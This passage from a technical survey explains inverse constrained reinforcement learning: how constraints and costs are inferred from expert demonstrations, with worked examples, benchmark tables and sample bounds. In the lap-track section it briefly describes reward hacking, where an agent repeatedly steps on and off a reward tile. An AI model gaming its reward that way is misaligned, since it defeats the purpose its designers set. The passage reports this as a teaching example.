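Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid. A simulated agent travelled from the bottom-left to the bottom-right corner, could move in eight directions, and lost reward for the distance it travelled. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified constraints on a feature, an action and states, with no false positives. It missed some others, such as a ban on moving diagonally up-left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

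They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations. A lower threshold led to more false constraints, and more demonstrations led to fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model's predictions matched the data closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor to a fixed goal. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the nominal reward from people walking through the same space when it was empty, so the inferred constraints represented whatever had changed since. The method found the obstacle in the middle of the floor but missed some of its squares, and it forbade three free squares. Once it had forbidden part of the obstacle, the model predicted few visits to the rest, so the remaining squares fell below the threshold. A lower threshold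 would have included them, but possibly more free squares too.

The method assumes a grid of separate states, so using it on people and robots, which move continuously, requires an approximation. Stocking and colleagues divided a pendulum's angle and speed into ten ranges each, which gave 100 cells. For each cell and action, they simulated the motion over a short interval to find the next cell. They also recorded every candidate region the pendulum crossed on the way, so that the model couldn't skip over a forbidden one. They report accurate inference for pendulum systems with two and four state variables, and hope to use the method to find joint problems in people with back pain. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten ranges per variable, a simulated robot with 18 state variables would need 10¹⁸ cells.

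### Replacing the list of cells with a classifier

Anwar and colleagues removed the need for cells in 2021. They train a neural network, the feasibility classifier ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 for a permitted state-action pair and near 0 for a forbidden one. The product of its outputs along a trajectory, ζ(τ), takes the place of the all-or-nothing test of whether the trajectory is permitted. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration becomes

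L = mean over demonstrations of [β R(τ) + log ζ(τ)] − log Σ exp(β R(τ)) ζ(τ)

where the last sum runs over all trajectories, or becomes an integral if they are continuous. Its gradient with respect to the network's weights has a simple form:

∇L = mean over demonstrations of ∇ log ζ(τ) − mean over the policy's trajectories of ∇ log ζ(τ).

Here the policy is the maximum entropy policy under the current classifier. The gradient raises the classifier's output where the expert goes and lowers it where the policy goes. If the policy behaves like the expert, these two effects cancel and learning stops.

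In the three-route example with a ban on the short route, suppose the classifier has a separate output for each route and all three outputs start near 1. The table shows the first update.

| Route | Expert | Policy at the start | Gradient for log ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0% | 66.5% | −0.665 |
| Long | 73.1% | 24.5% | +0.486 |
| Third | 26.9% | 9.0% | +0.179 |

The output for the short route falls, while the outputs for the other two routes are already close to their maximum. As the policy takes the short route less often, its choices approach the expert's and the gradient shrinks to zero.

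The observer doesn't need to know the dynamics to estimate this gradient, because recorded trajectories are enough. Training alternates between the policy and the classifier:

1. Treat 1 − ζ as a cost and train a policy to maximise the known reward within a budget for that cost.
2. Record a set of the policy's trajectories.
3. Update the classifier with the gradient, then return to step 1.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) alternates in the same way, with the classifier in an outer loop and the policy in an inner loop.

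Training a policy is slow, so Anwar and colleagues make up to ten updates to the classifier between rounds of policy training. During these updates the trajectories still come from the old policy. To correct for this, they weight each step by the ratio of the new ζ to the old one, so a step that the classifier now rates half as feasible counts half as much. They also end the updates early if the policy implied by the new classifier would differ too much from the one that produced the data. In tests on one simulated robot, they found both measures important to the method's success.

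With limited data, the network could learn to forbid everything outside the demonstrations, just as an unrestricted search would. Anwar and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to 1 − ζ, summed over the expert's and the policy's trajectories. A ban then improves the objective only if it raises the likelihood by more than the penalty. The penalty is a continuous counterpart of preferring the smallest forbidden set, but it applies only to trajectories in the data. Elsewhere, the output depends on how the network generalises.

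### A hard constraint trained as a soft one

The intended budget is zero, but Anwar and colleagues describe training with a very small positive budget because the classifier never outputs exactly 1. These small shortfalls compound over a run. If ζ is 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps, the product of those values is only 0.37.

Their list of settings nevertheless gives the budget as 0.0 for every experiment. If that figure isn't rounded, the multiplier λ would keep rising throughout training, because the cost would always be above the budget. The list also gives the entropy term a weight of zero, although the gradient assumes a maximum entropy policy. The proof that constrained training produces the maximum entropy distribution also has a gap. It picks λ separately for each trajectory, zero for those within the budget and infinite for the rest, but training uses a single λ for all trajectories.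 Like any finite penalty, this makes forbidden trajectories rarer without removing them. The experiments therefore support a practical method based on the likelihood, but they don't show that it maximises the likelihood exactly.

### The lap track and the simulated robots

Anwar and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. The first trains an ordinary binary classifier to separate the expert's trajectories from the nominal agent's, then trains a policy under the resulting constraint. The second adapts GAIL, the adversarial imitation method from the previous section, by adding log ζ to the known reward, which heavily penalizes pairs with ζ near zero.

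The first environment was a lap track on an 11-by-11 grid. The designer wants the agent to drive clockwise and gives it a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. An agent that optimizes only this reward steps on and off one such tile and collects more reward than the expert, who drives around the track. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The learner received a single expert run of 200 steps.

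The other two environments used simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. HalfCheetah has 18 state variables and six action variables, and Ant has 113 and eight. The reward depended on distance covered in any direction, and both robots move backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden constraint was a wall behind them that blocked every position with x below −3. The learner received ten expert runs of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 45 runs of 500 steps for Ant.

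In these tests, an agent had to earn reward in an environment that ended the run at the first violation. The ICRL method and the GAIL baseline both reached the expert's level in all three environments, while the binary classifier did much worse. It took further tests to distinguish ICRL from GAIL.

The difference appeared when Anwar and colleagues gave the constraints learned from Ant to two new agents. One was Point, a simple robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. Point and Ant have only a position in common, so they retrained the classifiers on Ant's x and y coordinates alone. The other was an Ant with two disabled legs. In both cases, only the agents trained under the ICRL constraint reached the expert's level.

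Agents trained under either baseline's constraint never violated the true one, but they earned even less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines had forbidden too many state-action pairs. Counting violations alone would miss this error, because a rule against moving at all would also prevent every violation. The ICRL constraint's transfer to two new agents is encouraging, though both agents faced the same wall.

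### Later tests on simulated robots

These environments became part of a standard benchmark. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) added walls to five simulated control tasks, including HalfCheetah and Ant, and built further tests from recorded highway traffic. They included Anwar and colleagues' method and both of its baselines. The benchmark measures the share of runs with a violation and the reward the agent collects before its first one. The reward measure reveals constraints that are too strict, because an agent that hardly moves under them earns little.

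Later work also found that the policy and the expert pass through many of the same safe states early in training, so the gradient pushes the classifier to mark those states as both safe and forbidden. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, this can slow training and lead the classifier to mark safe states as forbidden. To address this, Peng and Billard proposed a method in 2024 that first identifies the policy's states that are reliably infeasible, then trains the classifier to separate those from the expert's.

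A more practical objection is that the learner has to act to learn. Its early policies run through the wall because it hasn't yet inferred that the wall is there. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. ICSDICE, a method from 2024, avoids this by learning from a fixed dataset, but that dataset may contain violations.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. They fit a model of the dynamics to the expert's own data and combine two kinds of evidence:

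- Wherever a small change to the expert's path would have earned more, something must have held the expert back. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe an optimum under constraints, express this as an equation between the slopes of the reward and the constraint.
- The learned model generates nearby paths with higher reward. Since the expert didn't take them, the method treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour, although no robot ever carries them out.

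Zhang and colleagues report that, on simulated control tasks, including some with high-dimensional robots, their method learns more accurate constraints and safer policies from less data than existing methods for fixed datasets. The method assumes that the expert is at least locally optimal. A careless expert passes up small improvements even when they are allowed, and under the maximum entropy model an untaken small improvement is only weak evidence of a constraint.

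These classifiers all evaluate one state-action pair at a time, so they can't represent a rule about order, such as "collect the key before opening the door", unless the state records what has already happened. *ILCL* (2025) learns logical constraints from demonstrations that follow temporal rules, and uses maximum likelihood ICRL as a baseline.

### Why the first model fails in random environments

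Scobee and Sastry's formula deletes forbidden trajectories. This gives wrong predictions in a random environment, as the earlier risky shortcut example showed, and it also distorts the inference.

Suppose an agent can take a safe path with a reward of 0 or a shortcut with a reward of 2, with β = 1. Half the time, the shortcut leads through mud. Without a constraint, the agent takes the shortcut 88% of the time. If a rule bans the mud, the agent has to give up the shortcut, because it can't control whether the shortcut is muddy. A model that weights each trajectory by its reward and the probability of its chance outcomes gives the muddy trajectory a probability of only 44%.

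Under the trajectory model, ten observed trips along the safe path raise the likelihood of the ban by a factor of about 330. The correct factor is 1.7 billion, because an unconstrained agent chooses the safe path only 12% of the time and a constrained one always does.

For random environments, Scobee and Sastry suggest removing the transitions that lead to dead ends and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. They point out that this describes only runs that someone has selected as demonstrations. In the example, it would suit a dataset in which the agent takes the shortcut freely and an editor deletes every muddy run.

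McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, solved the problem with the maximum causal entropy model. In place of 1 − p, they use a quantity F, which they compute backwards from the final step:

F(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp(E[log F(s′)])

The sum runs over the actions that the new constraint permits, π is the policy before the constraint is added, and F is 1 at the end. In a deterministic environment, F equals 1 − p. In the mud example, only the safe path remains, so F is 0.12 and ten trips give the correct factor, (1/F)¹⁰.

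The formula averages log F over the next states because the agent doesn't choose among them. If an action leads with equal probability to a state where F is 1 and one where it is 0.25, the formula gives 0.5, while an ordinary average would give 0.625. McPherson and colleagues treat 1/F as the factor for every demonstration. The exact factor for a single run also depends on the random transitions in that run, but its logarithm is log(1/F) on average. One backward pass computes F for all the candidates, and the computing time grows with the number of states and actions just as in the deterministic method.

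A strict ban may also be impossible to obey in a random environment. McPherson and colleagues allow chance constraints, which permit an action if its probability of leading to a forbidden state x is at most ψ(x). The ban is absolute when ψ(x) = 0 and has no effect when ψ(x) = 1. The limit applies to each action separately, so it isn't a budget for the whole run. An agent that takes a 25% risk at each of ten steps has a 94% chance of entering the forbidden state at least once.

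The method sets ψ(x) to the risk of the riskiest action the expert took near x, which is the lowest limit that every demonstration satisfies. It then raises ψ(x) where necessary so that every state next to x keeps at least one permitted action. For the robot on the pier, every action in lane 1 carries a 10% risk of ending in the water, so the inferred limit for the water can't be below 10%.

They tested the method on a grid with eight directions of movement, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction. The real constraints and the candidates all had the same risk limit of 25%, so the test didn't check whether the method can infer a risk limit. With 100 demonstrations, the first five constraints the method chose were real. The first four raised the likelihood sharply and the fifth much less. The sixth was false, a harmless cell on the edge of the area that the demonstrations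 covered. The real constraints still missing lay outside that area.

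## Inferring costs when some cost is allowed

The zero-budget methods in the previous section never ban a state that the expert has entered. With a positive budget, a visit no longer proves that a state is free of cost. For example, in the two-state world with a budget of 2.5, the hesitant agent spends half its time staying in B, which is the only action with a cost.

When some cost is allowed, the evidence of a cost is in how often the expert does something. Suppose the three routes are worth 10, 9 and 8, the short route costs 1, and the budget is 0.09. A perfectly rational expert takes the short route on 9% of trips and the long route on 91%. In ten trips, it has a 61% chance of taking the short route at least once, and if it does, a method that looks only for bans would treat that route as permitted. To infer the cost, the observer has to explain why the expert takes its best route so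 rarely, which involves two unknowns, the cost and the budget.

### Two changes that leave behaviour the same

The limit on expected cost is Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) b. Multiplying c and b by the same positive number doesn't change which occupancy measures satisfy it. The Lagrange multiplier λ is divided by that number, so the penalty λc stays the same. This holds for every reward and all dynamics, so watching the agent in other environments doesn't reveal the shared scale of c and b either.

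The second ambiguity is potential shaping. Multiply the flow equation for each state by a potential φ and add the equations up:

Σ μ(s, a) [φ(s) − γ E[φ(s′)]] = (1 − γ) Σ ν(s) φ(s)

Adding γ E[φ(s′)] − φ(s) to the cost lowers every policy's expected discounted cost by Σ ν(s) φ(s), which depends on where the agent starts but not on its policy. If the budget falls by the same amount, the feasible set doesn't change.

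The table shows two potentials applied to the two-state world, where the agent starts in A and the discount factor is 0.8. The first potential is 0 in A and 5 in B, and the second is −1 in both states.

| State and action | Original cost | First potential | Second potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, move | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B, move | 0 | −5 | 0.2 |
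| Budget | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The first potential replaces the cost of staying in B with a positive cost for entering it and a negative cost for leaving. An observer who assumes that costs are never negative can rule this out. The second adds a constant cost of 0.2 to every step and raises the budget to cover it. This makes no cost negative, so the observer can't rule it out and can't tell from behaviour which actions have zero cost.

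Unlike scaling, shaping depends on the dynamics and the starting state. If the agent started in B, the toll's budget would have to be −2.5 to match the original limit.

When the budget is zero, it matters which costs are positive but not how large they are. An observer who knows the budget is zero can therefore assume that every positive cost equals 1, without loss of generality.

### Assuming twice the true budget

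Suppose the observer knows exactly how often the expert takes each route, but believes the budget is 0.18 when it is really 0.09. The result depends on which costs the observer considers. The table gives the result for each case.

| Costs considered | Inferred cost of short route | Inferred cost of long route | Predicted use of short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | 2 | 0 | 9% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 9% |
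| Only 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 18% |

In the first row, the doubled cost cancels the doubled budget, so the prediction is correct. The mistake matters only if someone later combines the learned cost with the true budget. A cost of 2 and a budget of 0.09 would allow the short route on 4.5% of trips.

In the second row, the short route can't cost more than 1, so the expert's trips along it use only half of the assumed budget. An expert with unused budget would take that route more often. To explain why this expert doesn't, the observer has to assign the long route a cost of at least 0.10, although that route is actually free. In the third row, no cost fits the expert's behavior, and the closest fit predicts twice as many trips along the short route as the expert makes.

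### Adjusting the cost until the behaviour matches

In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) present what they believe is the first method to learn a cost function with a limit on its expected total, as in a CMDP. They assume the reward is known and learn a single cost function. They also fix the budget in advance, and point out that this does not reduce generality as long as the learned cost can take any value.

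The method alternates between two steps, and keeps every policy it finds:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward within the budget under the current cost, and add it to the collection.
2. Change the cost so that the cheapest policy in the collection becomes as expensive as possible, while the expert's own expected cost stays within the budget.

In the three-route example with the correct budget of 0.09, all costs start at 0, so the first policy always takes the short route. The second step raises that route's cost as far as it can while keeping the expert within budget. The expert takes the short route on 9% of trips, so its cost can rise to 1 if the long route's cost stays at 0. The next policy takes the short route on 9% of trips and the long route on the rest, as the expert does. Neither step determines the cost of the third route, because no policy in the collection uses it.

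Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert, if the expert's policy is the only one that earns its expected reward. This is a demanding assumption. For example, in the two-state world, the hesitant agent earns 1.25, and so does an agent that moves to B and stays there in about 90% of runs and moves at every step in the others.

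The practical version gives up the guarantee. Instead of the cheapest policy in the collection, it raises the average cost of a weighted mixture of all of them. The cost is a neural network, which training adjusts to minimise

−J_mix(c) + w max(0, J_E(c) − b)

where J_mix and J_E are the expected costs of the mixture and the expert, and w is a fixed weight. The second term is zero while the expert is within budget. Gaurav and colleagues preferred this penalty to a Lagrange multiplier, which oscillated in their tests.

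As with the classifiers in the previous section, training both raises and lowers the cost of states that the policies share with the expert. To reduce this conflict, the method fits a probability model to the expert's state-action pairs and gives more weight to policies and trajectories that look unlike them, but this helped only slightly.

The network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so fixing the budget can now cause errors. The network can represent the true costs if they also lie in that range and the budget is right. If the budget is too large, the network may have to assign costs to harmless states, as in the second row of the table above.

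Gaurav and colleagues tested the method on two 7-by-7 grids and two versions of CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. They compared it with the zero-budget method of Anwar and colleagues and with a baseline based on GAIL. Each cell of the table shows the mean squared error of the learned cost, followed by the difference between the agent's and the expert's visits to states and actions. Lower is better for both.

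| Task | GAIL baseline | Zero-budget method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 / 1.76 | 0.11 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 / 1.29 | 0.21 / 2.15 | 0.04 / 1.26 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.12 / 1.80 | 0.21 / 12.32 | 0.02 / 1.63 |
| CartPole, middle | 0.25 / 7.23 | 0.27 / 13.21 | 0.08 / 3.04 |

The new method had the lowest average on both measures in every task. But on grid B, the GAIL baseline matched the expert's behaviour almost as well with a much less accurate cost, so similar behaviour is weak evidence that a learned cost is correct. The comparison with the zero-budget method isn't entirely fair, because that method looks for hard constraints. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that it may also need more careful tuning or may handle complex constraints poorly.

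They also applied their method to versions of the Ant and HalfCheetah robot tasks and to recorded traffic on German highways. In one highway task, the cost depends on a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front. The new method assigned a high cost to fewer of the states that human drivers visited than either baseline did. This is encouraging, but nobody knows the drivers' true constraint, and a cost of zero everywhere would do even better on this test.

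The method can't distinguish an expert who acts suboptimally from one who is acting under a constraint. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given suboptimal demonstrations, it would learn a different constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal.

### From an average to a share of runs

A cost function learned this way limits only the average cost over runs. *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) shows that a constraint on expected cost with a modified budget also implies a probabilistic constraint, which limits the share of runs that cost too much.

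Markov's inequality gives a budget for the average cost that is low enough to limit how often runs exceed a given cost. If costs are never negative and the average is m, at most a share m/b of runs can cost more than b. Keeping the average at or below 2 is therefore enough to keep at least 90% of runs within a cost of 20. An observer can then reuse the method for constraints on expected cost with this lower budget.

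But this is much stricter than necessary. An expert whose every run costs 15 always stays within the limit of 20. If the observer assumes an average budget of 2, the learned cost of the expert's runs can average no more than 2, so the observer must greatly underestimate the cost along the expert's path.

The reduction also fails when some cost is unavoidable. In one of Gaurav's grids, the costly area overlaps the area where the agent starts, so some runs begin with a violation. The expected constraint is always broken there, and a smaller budget makes the problem harder. He developed a second method that learns the probabilistic constraint directly. It still alternates between updating the policy and the cost, but replaces the expected cost with a smooth approximation of the share of runs within budget. In that grid, it found a constraint that held in at least 60% of runs, as required.

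### Learning the penalty instead

Two other methods do not require choosing a budget. They rely on the result that an entropy-regularised agent with a positive budget behaves like an unconstrained agent with reward r − λc. If the observer knows r, it can infer the penalty λc from behaviour without separating λ from c.

In the three-route example with entropy and β = 1, the observer would find that the penalty is 3 higher on the short route than on the long one. Doubling the cost and the budget would halve λ and leave this difference at 3, so the scale ambiguity disappears. The shaping ambiguity remains, since adding the same penalty to all three routes would not change the behavior.

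The drawback appears when the reward changes. If the short route's reward rises from 10 to 12, an agent with a fixed penalty of 3 takes that route 42% of the time. An agent with a budget of 0.09 still takes it only 9% of the time, because the penalty rises to enforce the budget.

In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) represent the penalty as a weighted sum of features and subtract it from the known reward. The weight on a feature rises if the current policy encounters it more often than the demonstrators do, and falls if the policy encounters it less often. Their definition of a constrained MDP includes a budget, but the method doesn't use one.

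*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) uses essentially the same update and resets any negative weight to zero. Its "budget" is a tolerance on the match between the policy and the expert, rather than a limit on cost. The tolerance appears with opposite signs in the paper's optimisation problem and its Lagrangian, so the update is easiest to interpret when the tolerance is zero.

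The methods differ more in how they treat chance. Glazier and colleagues cite the causal model, but their formula weights each trajectory by its exponentiated reward and the probability of its random transitions. This is the formula that made the risky shortcut look safe in the first section. Baert and colleagues average over the next state, as the causal model requires. They prove that their method converges when states and actions are finite. For continuous tasks, they replace the fixed features with a neural network.

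Their results fit this difference. In a grid where some moves went to a random neighbouring cell, their method lost a little reward and violated the constraints slightly more often as randomness increased. Two methods based on the non-causal model did well only when randomness was low.

In simulated robot tasks, Baert and colleagues' method earned more reward with fewer violations than competing methods on HalfCheetah, Walker and the inverted pendulum, and performed about the same as them on Ant. With an entropy weight of 0.0001, the share of steps with a violation was zero on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker, 0.2% on Swimmer and 11% on the pendulum. Any violation counts as a failure in these tests, so they don't measure how well the method recovers a positive budget.

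Glazier and colleagues tested their method on 9-by-9 grids where 10% of moves failed. Every constraint had a penalty of 50, and a step in one of the four main directions cost 4. With enough demonstrations, the method rarely added false constraints or underestimated real ones. But avoiding a penalty of 50 justifies a detour of up to 12 steps, which makes the penalty close to a ban on a grid of that size, so the tests provide little evidence about how well the method infers mild penalties.

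To compare their results with methods that infer bans, they also convert each penalty into a probability that the action is constrained:

sigmoid((penalty − σ) / σ)

Here σ measures how much rewards vary across the known and learned models, and the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. A penalty of σ gives 50%, and a penalty of zero still gives 27%. The result is better read as a score than as a calibrated probability. With a threshold of 0.6, the method made fewer false inferences than Scobee and Sastry's when there were few demonstrations, and about as many when there were more.

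### The set of all costs that fit

These methods each return one cost, although many may fit. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, try to describe all the costs that fit, which they call the feasible cost set. They assume either a budget of zero or a positive budget and a deterministic expert. If an expert with a positive budget randomises in some state, the actions it chooses there may have different costs, and the observer knows only their average.

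This excludes many of the cases that make positive budgets interesting, including the hesitant agent.

The description uses the reward advantage A(s, a), which is how much more reward the expert would earn by taking action a once in state s and then returning to its usual policy. Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected discounted cost of doing so, and V_c(s) the expert's usual expected cost from s. A cost belongs to the set if it meets three conditions:

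- For every action the expert takes, Q_c equals V_c.
- For every unused action with a positive advantage, Q_c is greater than V_c.
- For every other unused action, Q_c is at most V_c.

The second condition explains why the expert passes up extra reward. The third expresses the preference for the smallest constraint set, since an action that earns no more than the expert's needs no constraint to explain why it goes unused. Together, the conditions give the formula

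c(s, a) = ζ(s, a) A(s, a) + V_c(s) − γ E[V_c(s′)]

where ζ is a non-negative factor that must be positive for every unused action with a positive advantage. The last two terms are potential shaping. At a budget of zero they vanish, because the expert never incurs any cost. If the expert always takes the long route in the three-route example, the short route has an advantage of 1 and can have any positive cost. The third route has an advantage of −1, so its cost is zero.

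With a positive budget, the three conditions aren't sufficient. Suppose the long route costs 1, the budget is 1, and the expert always takes that route. A cost of 1.5 for the short route and 0 for the third meets all three conditions. But an agent that takes the short route two thirds of the time and the third route otherwise also has an average cost of 1, and it earns 9.33 compared with the expert's 9. This cost therefore doesn't explain the expert's behaviour, because the expert isn't optimal under it. The conditions check each unused action separately, but a single value of λ has to make all of them unattractive at once. The problem doesn't arise at a budget of zero, because once every action with a positive advantage is banned, no combination of the others can beat the expert.

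### Exploring to estimate the set

To calculate the set, the observer needs to know the dynamics and the expert's policy. Yue and colleagues consider a learner that knows neither and must explore the environment to learn them. In each state it visits, the learner sees which action the expert would choose and where its own action leads. They prove that the error in the estimated cost of a state-action pair shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried that pair.

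The first algorithm, BEAR, uses the current error bound as a reward. It trains a policy to maximize this reward, which sends the learner to the states where its estimates are least certain. It then updates the estimates and repeats until the largest remaining error is small enough.

BEAR spends time exploring states that no good policy would visit. The second algorithm, PCSE, therefore explores only with policies that could still be optimal, given the current estimates. Their estimated reward must be within a margin of the highest estimated reward, and their estimated cost may exceed the lowest achievable cost by at most the budget plus a second margin. Both margins shrink as the estimates improve.

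With S states, A actions and a target error of ε, the number of samples that BEAR needs is at most of the order of

σ² S A / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here σ combines the sizes of the rewards and costs, the discount factor and the smallest non-zero advantage. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Because σ itself grows with 1/(1 − γ)², raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the bound about a million times if nothing else changes. A small advantage also raises the bound, since the learner needs more data to tell whether an unused action would have earned more.

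The bound for PCSE is the smaller of BEAR's bound and a second expression, of the order of

σ² (6ε′ + b)² S A / (g² ε²)

where ε′ is the error one round earlier and g is the smallest difference in expected cost between an action and the best policy. A smaller budget or a larger difference in cost therefore reduces the number of samples needed.

Both guarantees mean that every cost in the true set has a close counterpart in the estimated set, and vice versa. More samples make the estimated set more accurate, but they don't rule out any of the costs that truly fit the expert's behavior.

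Yue and colleagues compared the two algorithms with four standard exploration strategies on four grids where moves were random 5% of the time. PCSE needed the fewest samples. On two of the grids, the inferred constraints never fully matched the real ones, because some real constraints didn't affect what the expert did.

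## Using several tasks to separate rewards from constraints

An observer who knows neither the reward nor the constraint can't separate them by watching one task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that an entropy-regularised agent with a budget behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with reward r − λc, so its choices depend only on the difference between reward and penalty.

Suppose a driver with β = 1 takes the short route on 9.0% of trips, the long route on 66.5% and the third route on 24.5%. Each row of the table fits these percentages exactly. The last two columns show how often the driver would take the short route if that route's reward rose by 2 or fell by 5.

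| Rewards (short, long, third) | Limit | Short route now | Reward up by 2 | Reward down by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8 | short route on at most 9.0% of trips | 9.0% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| 20, 9, 8 | short route on at most 9.0% of trips | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 7, 9, 8 | none | 9.0% | 42% | 0.07% |
| 7, 12, 8 | long route on at most 66.5% of trips | 9.0% | 24.5% | 0.08% |

Two extra tasks are enough to identify one row. If the share stays at 9.0% when the reward rises, the short route must have a limit. If it drops to 1.3% when the reward falls, the original reward was 10, not 20.

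This works only because the observer knows how the reward changed. If the rewards of all the tasks are unknown and unrestricted, the observer can explain the behavior in each task with a separate reward and no constraint, so adding tasks doesn't reduce the ambiguity. Methods that use several tasks therefore require more information about the rewards, or they can give only a partial explanation.

### Why a shared penalty can fail

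*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that there may be no single penalty that can be subtracted from each task's own reward to represent the constraints, even if the observer knows every reward.

Their example has one state and two actions, and the agent may take each action at most half the time, so the only permitted policy is to flip a fair coin. In one task, both actions earn 1. In another, the first action earns 0 and the second earns 1. An unconstrained agent without entropy regularisation flips a coin only if both actions earn the same after penalties. The first task therefore requires equal penalties, while the second requires a penalty that is larger by 1 for the second action, so no single set of penalties works for both tasks.

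An entropy-regularised agent has the same problem, because the penalty that enforces its budget changes with the reward.

### Why any mixture of safe behaviour is safe

Lindner and colleagues' own method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), determines which other policies must also be within the limits, without explaining the demonstrations.

Suppose that two policies with occupancy measures μ₁ and μ₂ both satisfy an unknown budget. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so a mixture with weight w on the first policy satisfies

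Σ [w μ₁ + (1 − w) μ₂] c = w Σ μ₁ c + (1 − w) Σ μ₂ c ≤ (1 − γ) b.

The weighted average of two costs within the budget is also within the budget, and the same holds for any number of policies and any number of costs. The set of all mixtures is called the convex hull of the demonstrations, and every policy whose occupancy measure lies in it is safe. The observer can rely on this guarantee without knowing the rewards, costs, budgets or dynamics. The demonstrators can even be bad at their tasks, provided they keep to the limits.

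In a large environment, CoCoRL replaces the occupancy measure with the expected discounted totals of a few features, such as speeding or driving off the road. The guarantee then requires that each true cost is a weighted sum of those features. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the feature totals of each demonstrated policy.
2. Compute the convex hull of these points. Each of its flat sides is a linear inequality, which serves as a cost function with a budget.
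3. Train an agent on the new reward within those budgets.

Suppose the short and long routes are the only ones available, and one driver never takes the short route while another takes it on 9% of trips. The hull contains every policy that takes the short route on between 0% and 9% of trips, so CoCoRL infers a limit of 9%.

The true limit could be higher, but without further assumptions, no policy outside the hull can be certified as safe. For any such policy, some combination of rewards and constraints makes every demonstration optimal and forbids that policy.

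If the demonstrators are also optimal for their own rewards, the observer can identify some policies as certainly forbidden. Suppose the driver who takes the short route on 9% of trips is not indifferent between the routes. The driver must prefer the short route, or they would never take it. They would therefore take it more often if they could, so any rate above 9% is over the limit. An indifferent driver might stop at 9% for no reason, but Lindner and colleagues exclude that case by assumption. With more features, there are usually some policies that the observer cannot identify as either allowed or forbidden.

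### When the safe set becomes large enough

A safe set can be too small to be useful. If the observer sees one driver, the hull is a single point, and the agent can only match that driver's feature totals. Lindner and colleagues therefore ask when the best policy in the hull becomes as good as the best policy that the true constraints allow.

They prove that this happens eventually if the demonstrators are optimal, all rewards are linear in the features, and the new reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. A linear reward has its maximum at a corner of the true safe set, so each optimal demonstration reveals a corner unless several points tie for the maximum. An agent with a new reward does worse than optimal only if no demonstrator has yet revealed the best corner for that reward. Because the rewards share a distribution, a corner that demonstrators rarely reveal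 is also rarely the best one for a new reward.

If the true safe set has at most V corners, the chance of any loss is at most δ after

k ≥ log(δ/V) / log(1 − δ/V)

demonstrations. For 10 corners and δ = 0.05 this gives 1,058, and for 100 corners about 15,200. The bound is loose. The proof adds up terms of the form p(1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability of a corner, and maximising each term exactly shows that 74 demonstrations are enough for 10 corners. The number of corners is the bigger worry, because it typically grows exponentially with the number of features.

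Lindner and colleagues extend the result to noisy demonstrators who choose better policies exponentially more often. Their proof treats a probability density as the probability of choosing a corner exactly, which is zero when policies vary continuously. The demonstrations can still come arbitrarily close to every corner, so the loss can shrink towards zero, but the stated bound gives little indication of how quickly. With β = 1, four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 10 corners, the bound is more than 10¹⁸ demonstrations.

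The safety guarantee also assumes exact feature totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost between 0 and 1 per step adds up to at most 10. For four constraints and 200 demonstrated policies, 1,937 recorded runs of each policy are then enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to keep any excess over the budgets below 0.5 with 95% probability. Lindner and colleagues' formula would require only 775 runs with four features, but it omits squares that appear in the underlying inequality. They also describe a more cautious version that keeps only points that lie in the hull for every plausible value of the estimates, but it can leave no safe policy when data are scarce.

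### What a budget of zero adds

If the budget could be any size, an observer can certify nothing beyond the hull, but an observer who knows the budget is zero can certify more.

Suppose two drivers cross a town by routes that meet at a junction. One takes road L1 to the junction and then L2, and the other takes R1 and then R2. A third driver wants to combine the routes by taking L1 and then R2. The table shows how often each route uses each road, ignoring discounting, and each route's total cost if L1 and R2 each cost 1 and the other roads cost 0.

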